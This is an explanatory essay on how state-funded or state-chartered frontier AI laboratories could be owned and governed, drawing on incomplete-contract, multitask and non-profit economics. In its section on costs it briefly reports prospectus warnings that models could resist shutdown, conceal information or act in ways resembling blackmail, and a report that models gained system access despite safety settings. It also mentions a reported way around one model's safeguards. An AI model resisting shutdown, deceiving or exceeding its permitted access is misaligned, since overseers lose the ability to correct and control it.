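# How publicly funded and state-chartered frontier AI laboratories can be governed

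## What it means for an AI laboratory to be publicly backed

A publicly backed AI laboratory is an organisation that develops artificial intelligence and that a state funds, founds, charters or partly owns. Such laboratories may have little else in common. One might be a government institute whose researchers draw a public salary, another a state-owned site that a university or company manages for a fee, and a third a private firm in which the treasury holds shares. Governments have become interested in all of them because frontier models, the most capable AI systems, now matter for cyber operations, intelligence work and military planning, and private companies build them. These companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and no state-run laboratory has yet led the development of frontier models.

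A government that wants more say over this work has to choose who will run the laboratory and on what terms. States have faced the same choice with nuclear weapons, defence research and electric power. Most of the evidence on how each option turns out comes from those fields and only partly applies to AI.

### Five rights that the word "public" runs together

The labels "public" and "private" combine at least five separate facts about a laboratory. The first is who pays for the work, whether through taxes, investment or sales. The second is who owns the assets, meaning the chips, the buildings and the model weights, which are the very large file of numbers that training produces and are, for practical purposes, the model. The third is who employs the staff, sets their pay and can dismiss them. The fourth is who decides whatever the law, the contract or the company's rules leave open, a power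 that economists call the residual control right. The fifth is who keeps the money left after the laboratory has met its fixed obligations, which is the residual claim.

Even in private firms, different parties can hold these rights. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its Claude models and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). Outside investors have supplied most of Anthropic's capital, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from its share prospectus that the founders will largely run the company through a special class of share. The founders and employees together can also overrule the trust that Anthropic set up to protect its public mission.

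A state can also separate the right to a company's profits from the right to control it. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* describes two current proposals. Publicly held non-voting shares would pass some of the AI companies' profits to citizens but give them no say in decisions. A golden share would let the state veto specified decisions but give it little or no share of the profits.

A principal is someone who delegates a task to an agent, who usually knows more about the work and may have different aims. Publicly backed laboratories involve a long chain of these relationships, in which voters delegate to a legislature, the legislature to a ministry, the ministry to a board or a contractor, and the board to a director and the researchers. A charter is the founding law or legal instrument that sets out an institution's purpose and powers, who appoints its leaders and where its money comes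 from. A state-owned company has its own legal identity, accounts and staff, and the state holds all or most of its shares.

The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power producer owned by the US government, shows how state ownership can be combined with a charter. Congress wrote the Authority's purposes into a statute and left a board to run it. In 1921, Henry Ford had offered to buy the government's factories at Muscle Shoals, on the Tennessee River, and to lease the dam there. Kim recounts that Congress turned him down and that the later creation of the Authority extended public control over the region's power.

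There are three main ways to allocate the five rights. In a public-employee laboratory, managers and researchers are salaried employees of the state or of a body it owns. In a contractor-operated laboratory, the state owns or wholly funds the site, and an outside organisation runs it for a fee under a fixed-term contract. In an equity-run laboratory, managers and staff hold shares or similar claims, and the state funds, charters or partly owns the laboratory.

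| | Public-employee laboratory | Contractor-operated laboratory | Equity-run laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The state | The state, which covers costs and adds a fee | Investors and customers, with the state as one funder among them or as the main one |
| Who owns the assets | The state, or a body it owns | Usually the state | The company |
| Who employs the staff | The state, or a body it owns | The operator | The company, which pays them partly in shares |
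| Who decides what no rule covers | A ministry, or a board that the state appoints | The state as owner; the operator in daily practice, until the contract ends | The board and whoever controls the votes, subject to any state veto |
| Who keeps the surplus | The state | The state; the operator keeps its fee | The shareholders, including staff and perhaps the state |
| Example outside frontier AI | Naval Research Laboratory (US) | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (US) | Intel, the chip maker, since the US government took a stake |

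Real institutions don't always fit a single column. A state-owned company with salaried managers belongs in the first column, but if it pays its researchers in shares, it is closer to the third. The fourth row is also less clear-cut than it appears in the table, because an owner may hold every legal power over a laboratory and still depend on the operator's staff to tell it what the options are.

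### What a frontier laboratory has to do

A frontier laboratory has to secure a very large amount of computing capacity, or compute, usually long before it knows exactly how it will use it. It has to compete with every rival for a small pool of researchers. It has to guard its model weights, since anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. It also has to decide which models to train, when to stop a training run, and whether, when and to whom to release the result.

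Bad decisions about compute and hiring mainly hurt whoever funds the laboratory. If the funding is public, taxpayers lose money on a half-empty data centre, but nobody else is harmed. Mistakes in handling weights, training and release can harm people who have no contract with the laboratory and no seat on its board. For example, someone who steals the weights of a model that is good at finding software flaws can use it to attack anyone. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its models could resist shutdown, conceal information or behave in ways "resembling blackmail", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026). Inc. Russia reported in 2026 that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had gained access to internal and external computer systems despite their safety settings.

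The question of who decides has come up most sharply over the release of models. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the general public because of its skill at cyber operations, and gave it only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. It then released Fable 5, a public-access version, and the US government restricted access to that version too, because of a reported way around its safeguards. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes how cloud providers, laboratories, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvised a decision among themselves because no settled rule specified who had the authority to make it. Several parties were trying at once to exercise what economists call the residual control right.

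### What a frontier laboratory costs

Anthropic had to publish its accounts in October 2026, before it sold shares to the public, and they give the best available view of the cost. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026) and about $10 billion in the third quarter alone (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*, 2026). The nine-month total of roughly $19 billion was more than four times the figure for the same months of 2025.

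Public science budgets are smaller. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the basic research in US universities outside medicine, had about $9 billion for fiscal year 2024 and spread it over thousands of projects. One company spent more than that on computing in three months. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that people often propose as a model for shared AI research, runs on somewhat more than a billion Swiss francs a year.

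A public laboratory might have no customers to serve, but this would save it only a modest share of a compute bill like Anthropic's. Tom's Hardware estimated that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's first-half compute bill, and that training, research and internal use took at least 66%. A laboratory without customers would also forgo their revenue, which was about $17 billion in Anthropic's third quarter. Its government would have to fund all its research from the budget or let it sell something.

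Governments may find the length of computing commitments harder to manage than their size. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing, with about $70 billion due within twelve months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). It usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and when demand exceeded its bookings, it had to buy $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices. Its contracts with Google and Amazon run to 2033 and 2036, and it owes minimum payments whether or not it uses the chips. A laboratory whose funding is voted on each year could not easily sign such contracts, and would risk having to buy short-term capacity at higher prices instead.

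OpenAI's figures are less reliable because they come from leaks and investor presentations. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reported that the company's planned compute spending grew by more than $250 billion between February and July 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) cited people familiar with the company's finances. Cash burn is the amount by which cash spent exceeds cash received, so the $45 billion indicates how much outside funding a leading laboratory can need in a single year, not how much it spends on compute.

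### From contracts to nationalisation

A state can influence a laboratory without owning it, and most government involvement so far has fallen well short of ownership.

The mildest measure is an ordinary purchase. Anthropic supplied Claude to US classified systems on condition that it not be used for mass surveillance of Americans at home or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon reportedly pushed back, and the dispute showed how much control a supply contract leaves to the supplier. Reporting duties go a step further. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to share safety-test results under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. President Trump's order of June 2026 rejected any licensing scheme and set up a voluntary channel through which laboratories can give the government 30 days of access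 to a model before release.

Export and release controls give the state more power over a company, because they can override a decision the company has already made. Inc. Russia reported that in June 2026 the US government placed export restrictions on Anthropic over possible weaknesses in Fable, and that the company temporarily closed access to the model. Orders under the Defense Production Act go further, forcing a company to put government work first. The next step is partial state ownership, which President Trump has floated for the leading laboratories. The most extreme measure is nationalisation, in which the state takes over the company or its model.

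The Cairo Review expects Washington to move along this range in stages. The government would first demand visibility into training and testing, then require its permission for some deployments, then draw the laboratories into classified work and direct some use of their capacity. It would consider a takeover only if these earlier stages, known as soft nationalisation, failed or a crisis struck. On the same account, China has less need for formal seizure because it can already steer private laboratories through procurement, model registration, compute allocation and party channels. A blunt takeover might also drive away the engineers who make those laboratories valuable.

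Nearly every step short of part-ownership gives the state some control and leaves the other four rights roughly where they were. Nationalisation transfers the assets to the state but does not settle who will run them. The government would still have to decide whether to put the laboratory's researchers on the public payroll, hire a contractor, or leave the old managers in place with some of their shares.

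### How likely is a government-led laboratory?

The most careful attempt to quantify this is *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development*, a forecasting study from about May 2025. It reports on a three-hour online workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy with backgrounds in defence, intelligence, a national laboratory and AI companies.

The organisers specified an AI system that would make leading teams' research on algorithms and model designs go ten times as fast. They counted a project as government-led only if the government both decided when to start and stop developing the model and acquired the finished model to deploy as it saw fit. Participants assumed that such a system would first appear in the United States by the end of 2035. Each gave a private estimate with reasons, read the others' pseudonymous estimates, looked at data on 35 earlier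 American innovations, joined a moderated discussion, and then gave a final estimate.

The average of their median estimates was 34%, with an average 90% interval of 11% to 61%. The policy experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%. Based on history alone, the estimate would have been higher, because the government had led 78% of the very large projects in the data and 57% of the technologies with both civilian and harmful uses, though only 23% of past AI advances. Few participants changed their minds during the three-hour discussion, so the average conceals continuing disagreement.

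Participants divided the 34% among five scenarios. They gave 14 points to a consortium of several laboratories coordinated by the government, 9 to a single private contractor, 4 to a government laboratory, 4 to a company nationalised midway through the project, and 3 to a company under legal compulsion. Four participants doubted that government laboratories could catch up with industry in compute and especially in talent. Four thought the US government would avoid favouring one company, which would make a consortium more likely.

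These categories do not match the three structures in the table above. The workshop's "private contractor" is a private laboratory that builds the system under a government contract and keeps its own shareholders, so it is closest to the equity-run column. Its "government laboratory" includes both the Naval Research Laboratory, which the Navy owns and operates, and Lawrence Livermore, which the Department of Energy owns and a private partner operates. The forecast therefore does not give separate odds for laboratories run by public employees and those run by outside operators, and a consortium could contain any mixture of the three structures.

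Parts of the forecast are out of date. Several participants dismissed nationalisation and legal compulsion because the political climate was against them. By July 2026 Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) was attacking Republicans for giving the federal government stakes in private companies, and in October Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) argued from the left for a full takeover. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" as one response to superintelligence. Inc. Russia reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described to his staff a merger of the large laboratories on the model of CERN as one possible future, which resembles the workshop's favourite scenario on an international scale. These developments suggest that the 34% forecast was based too heavily on the politics of early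 2025.

Other developments lower the estimate. The participants reasoned that fast progress would leave a slow-moving government too little time to build anything of its own, and progress has been fast. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). This makes an early date easier to believe, though it doesn't establish a tenfold speed-up in research. One participant also doubted that Washington would pay the cost of competing with the companies, which has risen steeply since.

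None of the 2026 US measures described here would count as a government-led project under the workshop's definition, because early access to a model and restrictions on its release both leave the decision to train with the company. The 34% figure is too old to use as a current estimate. The ranking underlying it has held up better, since the US government has so far worked through the private laboratories instead of building a rival to them.

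## Why ownership matters when a contract cannot cover everything

A government's contract with a laboratory cannot specify every action or outcome that matters. Economists call such a contract incomplete, and whoever holds the residual control right decides what happens in the gaps. If the government could write down everything it wanted, and a court could check whether the laboratory had delivered it, ownership would matter very little, because the government could offer a civil servant or a company the same pay for the same results.

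*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) applies this idea to public services, mainly prisons, where gaps in a contract are easy to see. The American Correctional Association, which accredits prisons, had 463 standards for adult institutions, but most required only that a prison have a written policy on a subject, without specifying what the policy should say. One company ran a detention centre in New Jersey under a contract that listed the types of worker it had to hire. It hired guards whose previous job was watching goods in warehouses, which did not breach that clause.

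A contract with an AI laboratory would probably have similar gaps. It could require a set number of safety tests before the laboratory releases a model, but it could hardly specify how hard the testers must try to draw out dangerous behaviour.

### The model

A manager runs a facility, and an official acts for the rest of society. They sign a contract for a basic service at a fixed price, which is a fee if the manager is a private contractor and a wage if he is a public employee. The manager can then put effort into two things that the contract doesn't mention. Effort *e* goes into finding savings, which cut costs by c(e) but also lower quality by b(e). Effort *i* goes into improving the service, and the improvement is worth β(i) after its own costs. If B₀ and C₀ are the benefit and cost of the basic service, then

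B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

C = C₀ − c(e)

The manager also bears the cost of his own effort, e + i. Both sides can see what he is doing, but neither can prove it to a court, so they cannot use the contract to reward or punish it. They can only bargain afterwards over changes that both must agree to. In the model, they split the gains from any such bargain equally.

The total gain to everyone is c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i. It is largest when

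c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1

where the prime mark means the effect of a little more effort. The manager should keep looking for savings until one more dollar of effort saves just one dollar, after subtracting the quality lost. He should keep improving the service until one more dollar of effort adds just one dollar of quality.

A private owner does something else. He can introduce a saving without asking anyone, so he keeps all of c(e), while the loss of quality falls on the state. An improvement in quality earns him nothing unless the state agrees to pay for it, and in that bargain he gets half its value. He therefore chooses

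c′(e) = 1 and β′(i)/2 = 1

He cuts costs too far because the harm b(e) does not appear in his first condition, and he improves quality too little because of the half in his second condition.

A public employee needs the state's permission for every change. The official counts the lost quality, so the two of them bargain over the saving net of the damage. But the state can also manage partly without the employee, because once he has had an idea, a replacement can carry out some of it. The model uses λ, a number between 0 and 1, for the share of the gains that the state cannot obtain without him. The two sides bargain over that share, and he keeps half of it, or λ/2 of the total. He chooses

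(λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1 and (λ/2)β′(i) = 1

He weighs savings against quality correctly, but he receives at most half the benefit of anything he does, so he does too little to save money or improve quality.

Costs are therefore always lower under private ownership, but quality may be higher or lower. A private owner does more damage to quality by cutting costs but also makes more improvements, and either effect can be larger.

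### A worked example

Let c(e) = 20√e, β(i) = 20√i and λ = 0.5. Suppose first that b(e) = 16√e, so every dollar saved lowers the value of quality by 80 cents. The private owner sets c′(e) = 10/√e = 1, so e = 100 and he saves 200. He also sets β′(i)/2 = 5/√i = 1, so i = 25 and the improvement is worth 100. The savings lower the value of quality by 160 and his effort costs 125, so the net gain is 200 − 160 + 100 − 125 = 15. The public employee puts very little effort into savings (e = 0.25) and a moderate amount into quality (i = 6.25), for a net gain of 45.5.

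Now suppose that b(e) = 4√e, so that each dollar saved reduces quality by only 20 cents' worth. The private owner behaves as before, because his decision does not depend on b, but his savings now do little damage to quality.

| | e | i | Cost saved | Change in quality | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **b = 16√e** | | | | | |
| Best outcome | 4 | 100 | 40 | +168 | 104 |
| Private owner | 100 | 25 | 200 | −60 | 15 |
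| Public employee | 0.25 | 6.25 | 10 | +42 | 45.5 |
| **b = 4√e** | | | | | |
| Best outcome | 64 | 100 | 160 | +168 | 164 |
| Private owner | 100 | 25 | 200 | +60 | 135 |
| Public employee | 4 | 6.25 | 40 | +42 | 71.75 |

(The paper assumes that damage grows at a constant or rising rate as the manager puts in more effort. In the example it grows at a falling rate, which keeps the arithmetic simple and still gives a single best choice in each row.)

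With these numbers, private ownership is better as long as each dollar saved reduces the value of quality by less than about 63 cents. That threshold depends on how easily the state can replace the manager. If λ = 1, so that nobody else can carry out his ideas, a public employee has as much reason to improve quality as a private owner, and the threshold falls to about 33 cents. Researchers whom the state cannot replace therefore have more bargaining power inside a public laboratory, which gives them a stronger reason to do good work there, provided they join it. It isn't obvious how high λ is in AI. Much of what a good researcher knows is hard to write down, but ideas also spread quickly among colleagues, and a replacement can often use them.

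### Reading the model as a choice about safety testing

The variables in Hart and colleagues' model, which was not written about AI, apply naturally to a frontier laboratory. Effort *e* is the search for ways to spend less on safety testing, by running fewer or shorter tests or giving them less computing power. The saving c(e) is the money and time saved, and the damage b(e) is the expected harm from faults that proper testing would have found. Effort *i* is research that makes the models better or safer. Cutting tests back in ways that the contract permits is a form of quality shading, which means saving money or time by lowering quality that the contract does not specify.

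On this reading, the figure of 80 cents per dollar may be too low. Hart and colleagues assume that a saving is always worth at least as much as the quality it destroys, though they mention possible exceptions, such as a contractor who doesn't train his prison guards. Skipping a test on a model with dangerous skills could easily be another. If b(e) = 24√e in the example, the public employee skips no tests, because the official would never agree to it, and the net gain is 43.75. The private owner still chooses e = 100, which produces a net loss of 65.

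But private ownership can be better in this model even when the damage is large. If b(e) is again 16√e and the return on research rises by half, so that β(i) = 30√i, private ownership gives 108.75 and public ownership 100.19, although the private owner does as much damage as before. He is more willing to invest in research, and when research is productive enough, this outweighs the harm. Hart and colleagues find a clear case for public provision only where the damage is large and either improvements matter little or public employees have strong incentives to make them. They think prisons roughly fit that description. In schools and health care, both the damage and the value of innovation are large, so there is no clear answer in the basic model. The same is true of a frontier laboratory.

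Whether private or state ownership is better can depend on how much a contract can cover. The paper favours private firms for designing weapons, because innovation is very important and the buyer can test whether a weapon meets a stated level of performance. It favours the state for holding nuclear weapons, because no contract could cover every emergency in which they might matter. An AI model is like a new weapon to the extent that the state can specify and test what it needs, and like the nuclear stockpile to the extent that the important decisions come later and nobody can foresee them.

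An equity-run laboratory resembles the private owner in the model, but its managers share the gains from an innovation with outside shareholders as well as with the buyer, so their incentive to innovate may be weaker than the example implies. They still have an incentive to cut costs, because managers and shareholders can divide the savings among themselves.

A contractor-operated laboratory is harder to classify. Hart and colleagues treat a company that buys the right to run a state-owned prison for some years as if it owned the prison, because it decides what the contract leaves open during that time. But they assume the state pays a fixed price, so the operator keeps whatever it saves. If the state instead reimburses the operator's costs, the operator keeps none of the savings. They do not analyze cost reimbursement, noting only that it proved extremely expensive when used to pay American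 hospitals.

The example can be extended to cost reimbursement if auditors can verify the operator's costs. The operator then has no reason to look for savings, so e = 0. If it can still bargain for half the value of its improvements, it chooses i = 25, and the net gain is 75 whether the damage from savings is large or small. That is better than both other arrangements when b(e) = 16√e, but well below private ownership when b(e) = 4√e. In this example, reimbursing costs removes the operator's financial motive for skipping tests while keeping some of its incentive to innovate. However, the result depends on favorable assumptions about the operator. It leaves out the temptation to let costs grow, and an operator that expects to lose the next tender has less reason to invest in improvements.

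### What the model leaves out

The model has one facility and one buyer. Hart and colleagues also discuss what happens if customers can judge quality for themselves and choose among competing suppliers. A private owner who cuts quality then has to accept a lower price, so he bears the damage himself and makes the right choice. They expect this to work fairly well for schools and much less well for hospitals, where patients often cannot tell that a hospital has withheld care. An AI company's customers can judge whether a model writes good software, but they can't easily judge how thoroughly the company tested it for misuse, and they have little reason to pay for tests that protect strangers. Competition would therefore improve the quality that customers notice and leave much of b(e) unchanged.

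Competition also raises c(e) for a private laboratory, because if a rival is about to release a similar AI model, a month of testing may cost far more than the testers' wages. Public laboratories can face similar pressure. An official who believes that another country is close behind may approve a shorter testing period that he would otherwise have refused, and the public employee's advantage in the economic model depends entirely on the official's willingness to refuse.

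To block harmful savings, the official also has to recognize them. The model assumes that both sides can observe the manager's efforts and their effects, even though a court can't. In a frontier laboratory, the researchers may be the only people who know that a test was perfunctory. If the official can't see the damage, he will approve savings that he should have stopped, and public ownership loses much of its benefit. The problem is worse in a classified laboratory, where fewer outsiders can check.

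The official in the model cares about everyone in society except the manager, so in principle b(e) includes harm to citizens who never deal with the laboratory. It leaves out people in other countries, whom a stolen or faulty AI model could hurt just as much, and none of the three structures makes an official answerable to them. Both sides in the model also care only about average outcomes, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a trillion dollars counts the same as a certain loss of a billion. A government may reasonably want to give a possible catastrophe more weight.

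Real officials also have their own motives. Hart and colleagues consider a politician who takes bribes and decides whether to privatise a prison. A private owner expects to make money from his contract with the state, so he will bribe the politician to become the owner. A prospective public manager would pay little for the post, because the state could dismiss him before he had gained anything from it. The corrupt politician therefore privatises too much, while a politician who wants to give jobs to his supporters keeps too much in public hands. A government that privatises an AI laboratory should therefore be suspected of favouring particular companies, and one that keeps it public of favouring particular sites and payrolls.

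Governments also change their minds. The paper's example is foreign policy, which no contract could describe in advance. If a private company ran foreign policy, the government would have to pay the company to agree to each new policy. A state that funds a frontier laboratory may want to redirect the work every few months as the technology develops, and it would have to negotiate each change with a private owner. An employee has much less power to demand payment for such changes. The state can also dismiss an employee on suspicion, but it may have to wait for a clear breach of contract before acting against a private owner.

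### Why paying for measurable results can backfire

A government that cannot write quality into a contract may pay for whatever it can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that this can be worse than offering no bonus at all. They begin with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Such a bonus makes teachers work harder at the basic skills that the test covers and give less attention to the untested skills of curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

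In Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model, an employee divides his attention between tasks and finds effort equally burdensome whichever task he chooses. He will do some work without a bonus, because most people like working up to a point. Suppose the employer can measure only one of two tasks, and the job is worthless if the employee neglects the other. Any bonus for the measured task, however small, leads him to spend all his time on it. Under a fixed wage, he doesn't mind how he divides his time, so he follows instructions. The best contract therefore pays a fixed wage, even if the employee doesn't mind taking financial risks.

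The result is this extreme because the two tasks compete for the same attention. When work on one makes the other easier, the right bonus in the model is larger. Between these extremes, the right bonus for a task shrinks as competing tasks become harder to measure.

AI laboratories do plenty of work that is easy to measure, through benchmark scores, release dates and revenue, and plenty that is much harder to measure, such as careful testing and good security. Security is hard to observe because a theft that never happened leaves no record. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, a public-employee laboratory should pay flat salaries. The theory also explains the rules that tend to come with them. An employer that can't reward good work directly can make the alternatives less attractive, for example by banning outside business. Holmstrom and Milgrom regard the rigid rules of bureaucracies partly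 as a sensible response to work that is hard to measure, though researchers who could work elsewhere may disagree.

The advice for an outside operator depends on who owns the assets. Holmstrom and Milgrom use ownership to distinguish contractors from employees. A contractor owns the asset he works with and cares about its future value, so he needs a strong reward for current output to keep him from spending all his time looking after the asset. The same reward would lead an employee to neglect the asset, because he has no stake in its future value. Hart and colleagues would count the operator of a state-owned site as an owner because it makes the daily decisions, but under Holmstrom and Milgrom's test it is an employee. The state should then pay it a mostly flat fee, since a large bonus for hitting milestones would encourage it to neglect security, maintenance and anything else whose benefits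 arrive after its contract ends.

In an equity-run laboratory, shares give staff a stake in the company's future value, which offsets some of the temptation to chase quarterly results. But a share price can reflect only what investors know and care about, so shares do little to reward careful work that outsiders can't see or to discourage harm to people outside the company. They may still make staff wary of a disaster large enough to destroy the firm.

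The same theory suggests a remedy that any of the three structures could use. An employer that can divide work between two people should give one the tasks that are easy to measure and the other the tasks that are hard to measure, and offer strong bonuses only to the first. A laboratory could reward its training team for performance and put its safety testers on flat pay in a separate group. This keeps testers from neglecting their work to earn the training bonus, but a director whose pay depends on the release date could still overrule them.

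### Staff who share the mission

So far we have assumed that the manager cares about little except money and effort. *Competition and incentives with motivated agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) considers people who also care about their organisation's purpose. A researcher who wants AI to serve the public gets some satisfaction from seeing a public laboratory succeed, and will work for that as well as for pay.

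In a simple model, an employer pays a smaller bonus to an employee who values a project's success in itself, and gets more effort from him. Let the chance of success equal the employee's effort *x*, and suppose that effort reduces his payoff by x²/2. If he gets a bonus *w* for success and also values success in itself at θ, he chooses x = w + θ. An employer who gains π from success does best to offer w = (π − θ)/2. If π = 0.8, an employee who cares only about money gets a bonus of 0.4 and succeeds 40% of the time, while one who values success in itself at 0.4 gets a bonus of 0.2 and succeeds 60% of the time.

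Shared purpose can therefore substitute for strong financial incentives, and it matters most where such incentives do harm. If safety work is hard to measure, a tester who wants to find faults is more useful than any bonus scheme. This strengthens the case for a public-employee laboratory, and for an operator with a public purpose, such as a university. It doesn't rule out the equity-run laboratory, since some AI companies also recruit people who care about a public mission. Motivated people may still turn down a low salary. The calculation leaves out what they could earn elsewhere, which for AI researchers may be a great deal.

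The match between staff and mission also has a drawback. People who joined for one purpose tend to resist another, even when the change is good. If a new government turned a laboratory from medical research to military work, many researchers would value success less, and the laboratory would have to pay them more or accept less effort. A public-employee laboratory is the most exposed to this problem because elections can change its purpose. An operator with a long contract gives its staff some protection, but this makes the laboratory slower to follow legitimate instructions. In an equity-run laboratory, commercial success may also change the purpose.

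### How non-profit status softens incentives

A private organisation can also weaken its own incentive to pursue profit. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, ask why a founder who cares about his own income would start a non-profit. A non-profit may make a profit, but it may not distribute it to the people who control it. They can benefit only indirectly, through better offices, longer holidays or an easier working day, which are worth less to them than cash.

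That loss makes the promise of quality believable. Suppose a founder has already taken the customer's money and can now save costs by lowering quality in a way no court could detect. For each unit of quality he cuts, he suffers a loss of *s* in reputation or in conscience. In a for-profit firm he keeps the whole saving, so he chooses the quality *q* at which c′(q) = s, where c(q) is the cost of quality. In a non-profit each dollar saved is worth only *d* to him, with *d* less than 1, so he chooses the quality at which d × c′(q) = s. If c(q) = q²/2, s = 10 and d = 0.5, quality is 10 in the for-profit firm and 20 in the non-profit. Customers who understand this will pay more, and the higher price can make non-profit status worthwhile even for a selfish founder.

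On this argument, a state that can't monitor the work well has a reason to prefer a non-profit operator to a commercial one. Glaeser and Shleifer predict that governments that are bad at monitoring contracts will deal mainly with non-profits. The argument is also a reason to appoint board members who don't benefit from the organisation's perks, because they will be readier to insist that its money go into quality.

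But soft incentives have a drawback. Managers who can't take home a surplus may spend it on comfort or easier work instead of on the public. In an AI laboratory, they might spend it on computing time for whatever the senior researchers find interesting. A laboratory staffed by public employees has the same problem, because its managers can't take home a surplus either.

A nonprofit's promise not to distribute profits reassures customers only if the founders can't withdraw it later. If they can convert the organisation into a for-profit company and pay themselves the accumulated profits, customers have no reason to trust its nonprofit status. That status also becomes less attractive to founders as the business becomes more profitable, because they give up more cash for the same commitment. Both problems are relevant to AI, where a research project can become a very large business within a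 few years. Shareholder-owned laboratories don't make this promise. Some add a trust or a special board to protect a public purpose, but if a large enough majority of shareholders can change or overrule that body, it constrains the laboratory less than a binding ban on distributing profits would.

### Soft budgets

The Hungarian economist János Kornai noticed that state-owned firms in socialist economies could lose money year after year and still survive, because the government kept rescuing them. He called this a soft budget constraint. A manager who expects the state to cover the firm's losses has less reason to avoid them.

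A state can have good reason to rescue a project that should never have begun. Suppose a project will be worth 70 when finished but will cost 110, with 60 due at the start and 50 later. Once the state has spent the first 60, finishing looks better than stopping, because another 50 buys something worth 70. A manager who foresees this can get the project started by understating its cost. Large computing projects offer many chances to do this, since most of the money is spent before anyone knows how good the model will be.

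*Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* uses this idea to amend the model of Hart and colleagues. Hart and colleagues assumed that public managers are easier to replace than private ones. The later paper traces public managers' weak incentives to their lack of control rights, which makes it rational for the state to give them softer budgets. If that is right, a government can't give public managers strong incentives just by making them harder to dismiss. It would also have to convince them that it would let their projects fail.

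A public-employee laboratory is the most likely of the three to have a soft budget, though its money may still arrive late or in the wrong amounts. An operator whose costs the state reimburses has a soft budget by design, apart from the risk of losing the next contract. An equity-run laboratory normally has a harder budget because it has to satisfy investors. But if the state comes to regard the company as too important to national security to be allowed to fail, shareholders could keep the profits from a risky investment while taxpayers covered much of the loss. The shareholders would then have reason to take larger risks than either a fully private or a fully public owner would choose.

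A soft budget has some benefit for safety. In the earlier example with b(e) = 16√e, a private manager who kept only 20 cents of every dollar saved would reduce his effort on savings from 100 to 4, which is the best level. A laboratory with a soft budget likewise has less reason to save money on testing. It may still rush, because a generous budget does not slow down a manager who wants to be first.

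## The case for a public laboratory with its own employees

In economic theory, the main advantage of public employment is that it prevents harmful cost-cutting. People who want governments to build AI laboratories usually start from other concerns. They want the state to have AI that it doesn't buy from a handful of companies, and they want research that those companies have little reason to do or publish.

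Sitaraman and Pascal (2024) make this case for the United States in *The National Security Case for Public AI*. They want the government itself to own and operate some layers of the technology, including cloud computing, data and model development, which they call "public AI". They also want it to regulate private AI companies much as it regulates public utilities. A government could do either without the other, but only public ownership would create a public laboratory.

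Other writers use the term more loosely. According to a summary by the Economic Security Project, Nik Marda, Jasmine Sun and Mark Surman of Mozilla apply it to projects as varied as opening up voice data in more languages and paying for fellowships. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) identifies four approaches among government programmes around the world. Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence* lists them as outsourced provision, networked collaboration, state-corporate fusion and public options. A public-employee laboratory is closest to a public option, a service the government offers alongside private ones.

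### Independence from a few suppliers

Sitaraman and Pascal argue that when a government has only a few AI suppliers, the owners of those suppliers gain influence over public policy. Their example is Elon Musk, whose control of the Starlink satellite network gave him a say in the war in Ukraine. They also warn that a contractor could withhold a critical service because its leaders disagree with the government. A public system, they write, would be "free from conflicts of interest or the whims of powerful private citizens".

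Glenn Lockwood, who works in the AI infrastructure business, rejected most of this in *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024). His notes on the paper, *The National Security Case for Public AI*, answer it passage by passage. He asked when a major technology firm had ever withheld a product in this way, and he doubted that a successful company would damage a long relationship to spite one president. Anthropic's later dispute with the Pentagon over its conditions for supplying Claude is a partial answer, though the company did not withdraw the model. People who think Anthropic was right may not want the state to be fully independent of its suppliers, since a supplier's refusal can also restrain a government.

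In Europe the worry is mainly about foreign governments. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in December 2026 that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year (Hürriyet Daily News, *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, 2026). A Commission report from June listed the EU's five largest cloud providers, all American, and warned of service interruptions and foreign access to data (WPXI, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). That same month, US export restrictions led Anthropic to close access to its Fable model temporarily, and a European hospital or ministry that relied on it could have done nothing.

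Sitaraman and Pascal expect a public laboratory to help even when the government still buys from companies. Its staff could judge what contractors offer, and suppliers would have to charge less if the state could build the same thing itself. Harvard's Ash Center also urges government to recruit technical staff so that it depends less on outsourcing. The argument about expertise is stronger than the one about price, because a modest laboratory could teach officials to recognise a poor product. A threat to build a rival model will not lower a company's prices unless the company believes it, and a supplier that spends as much on computing as Anthropic knows that few governments could match it.

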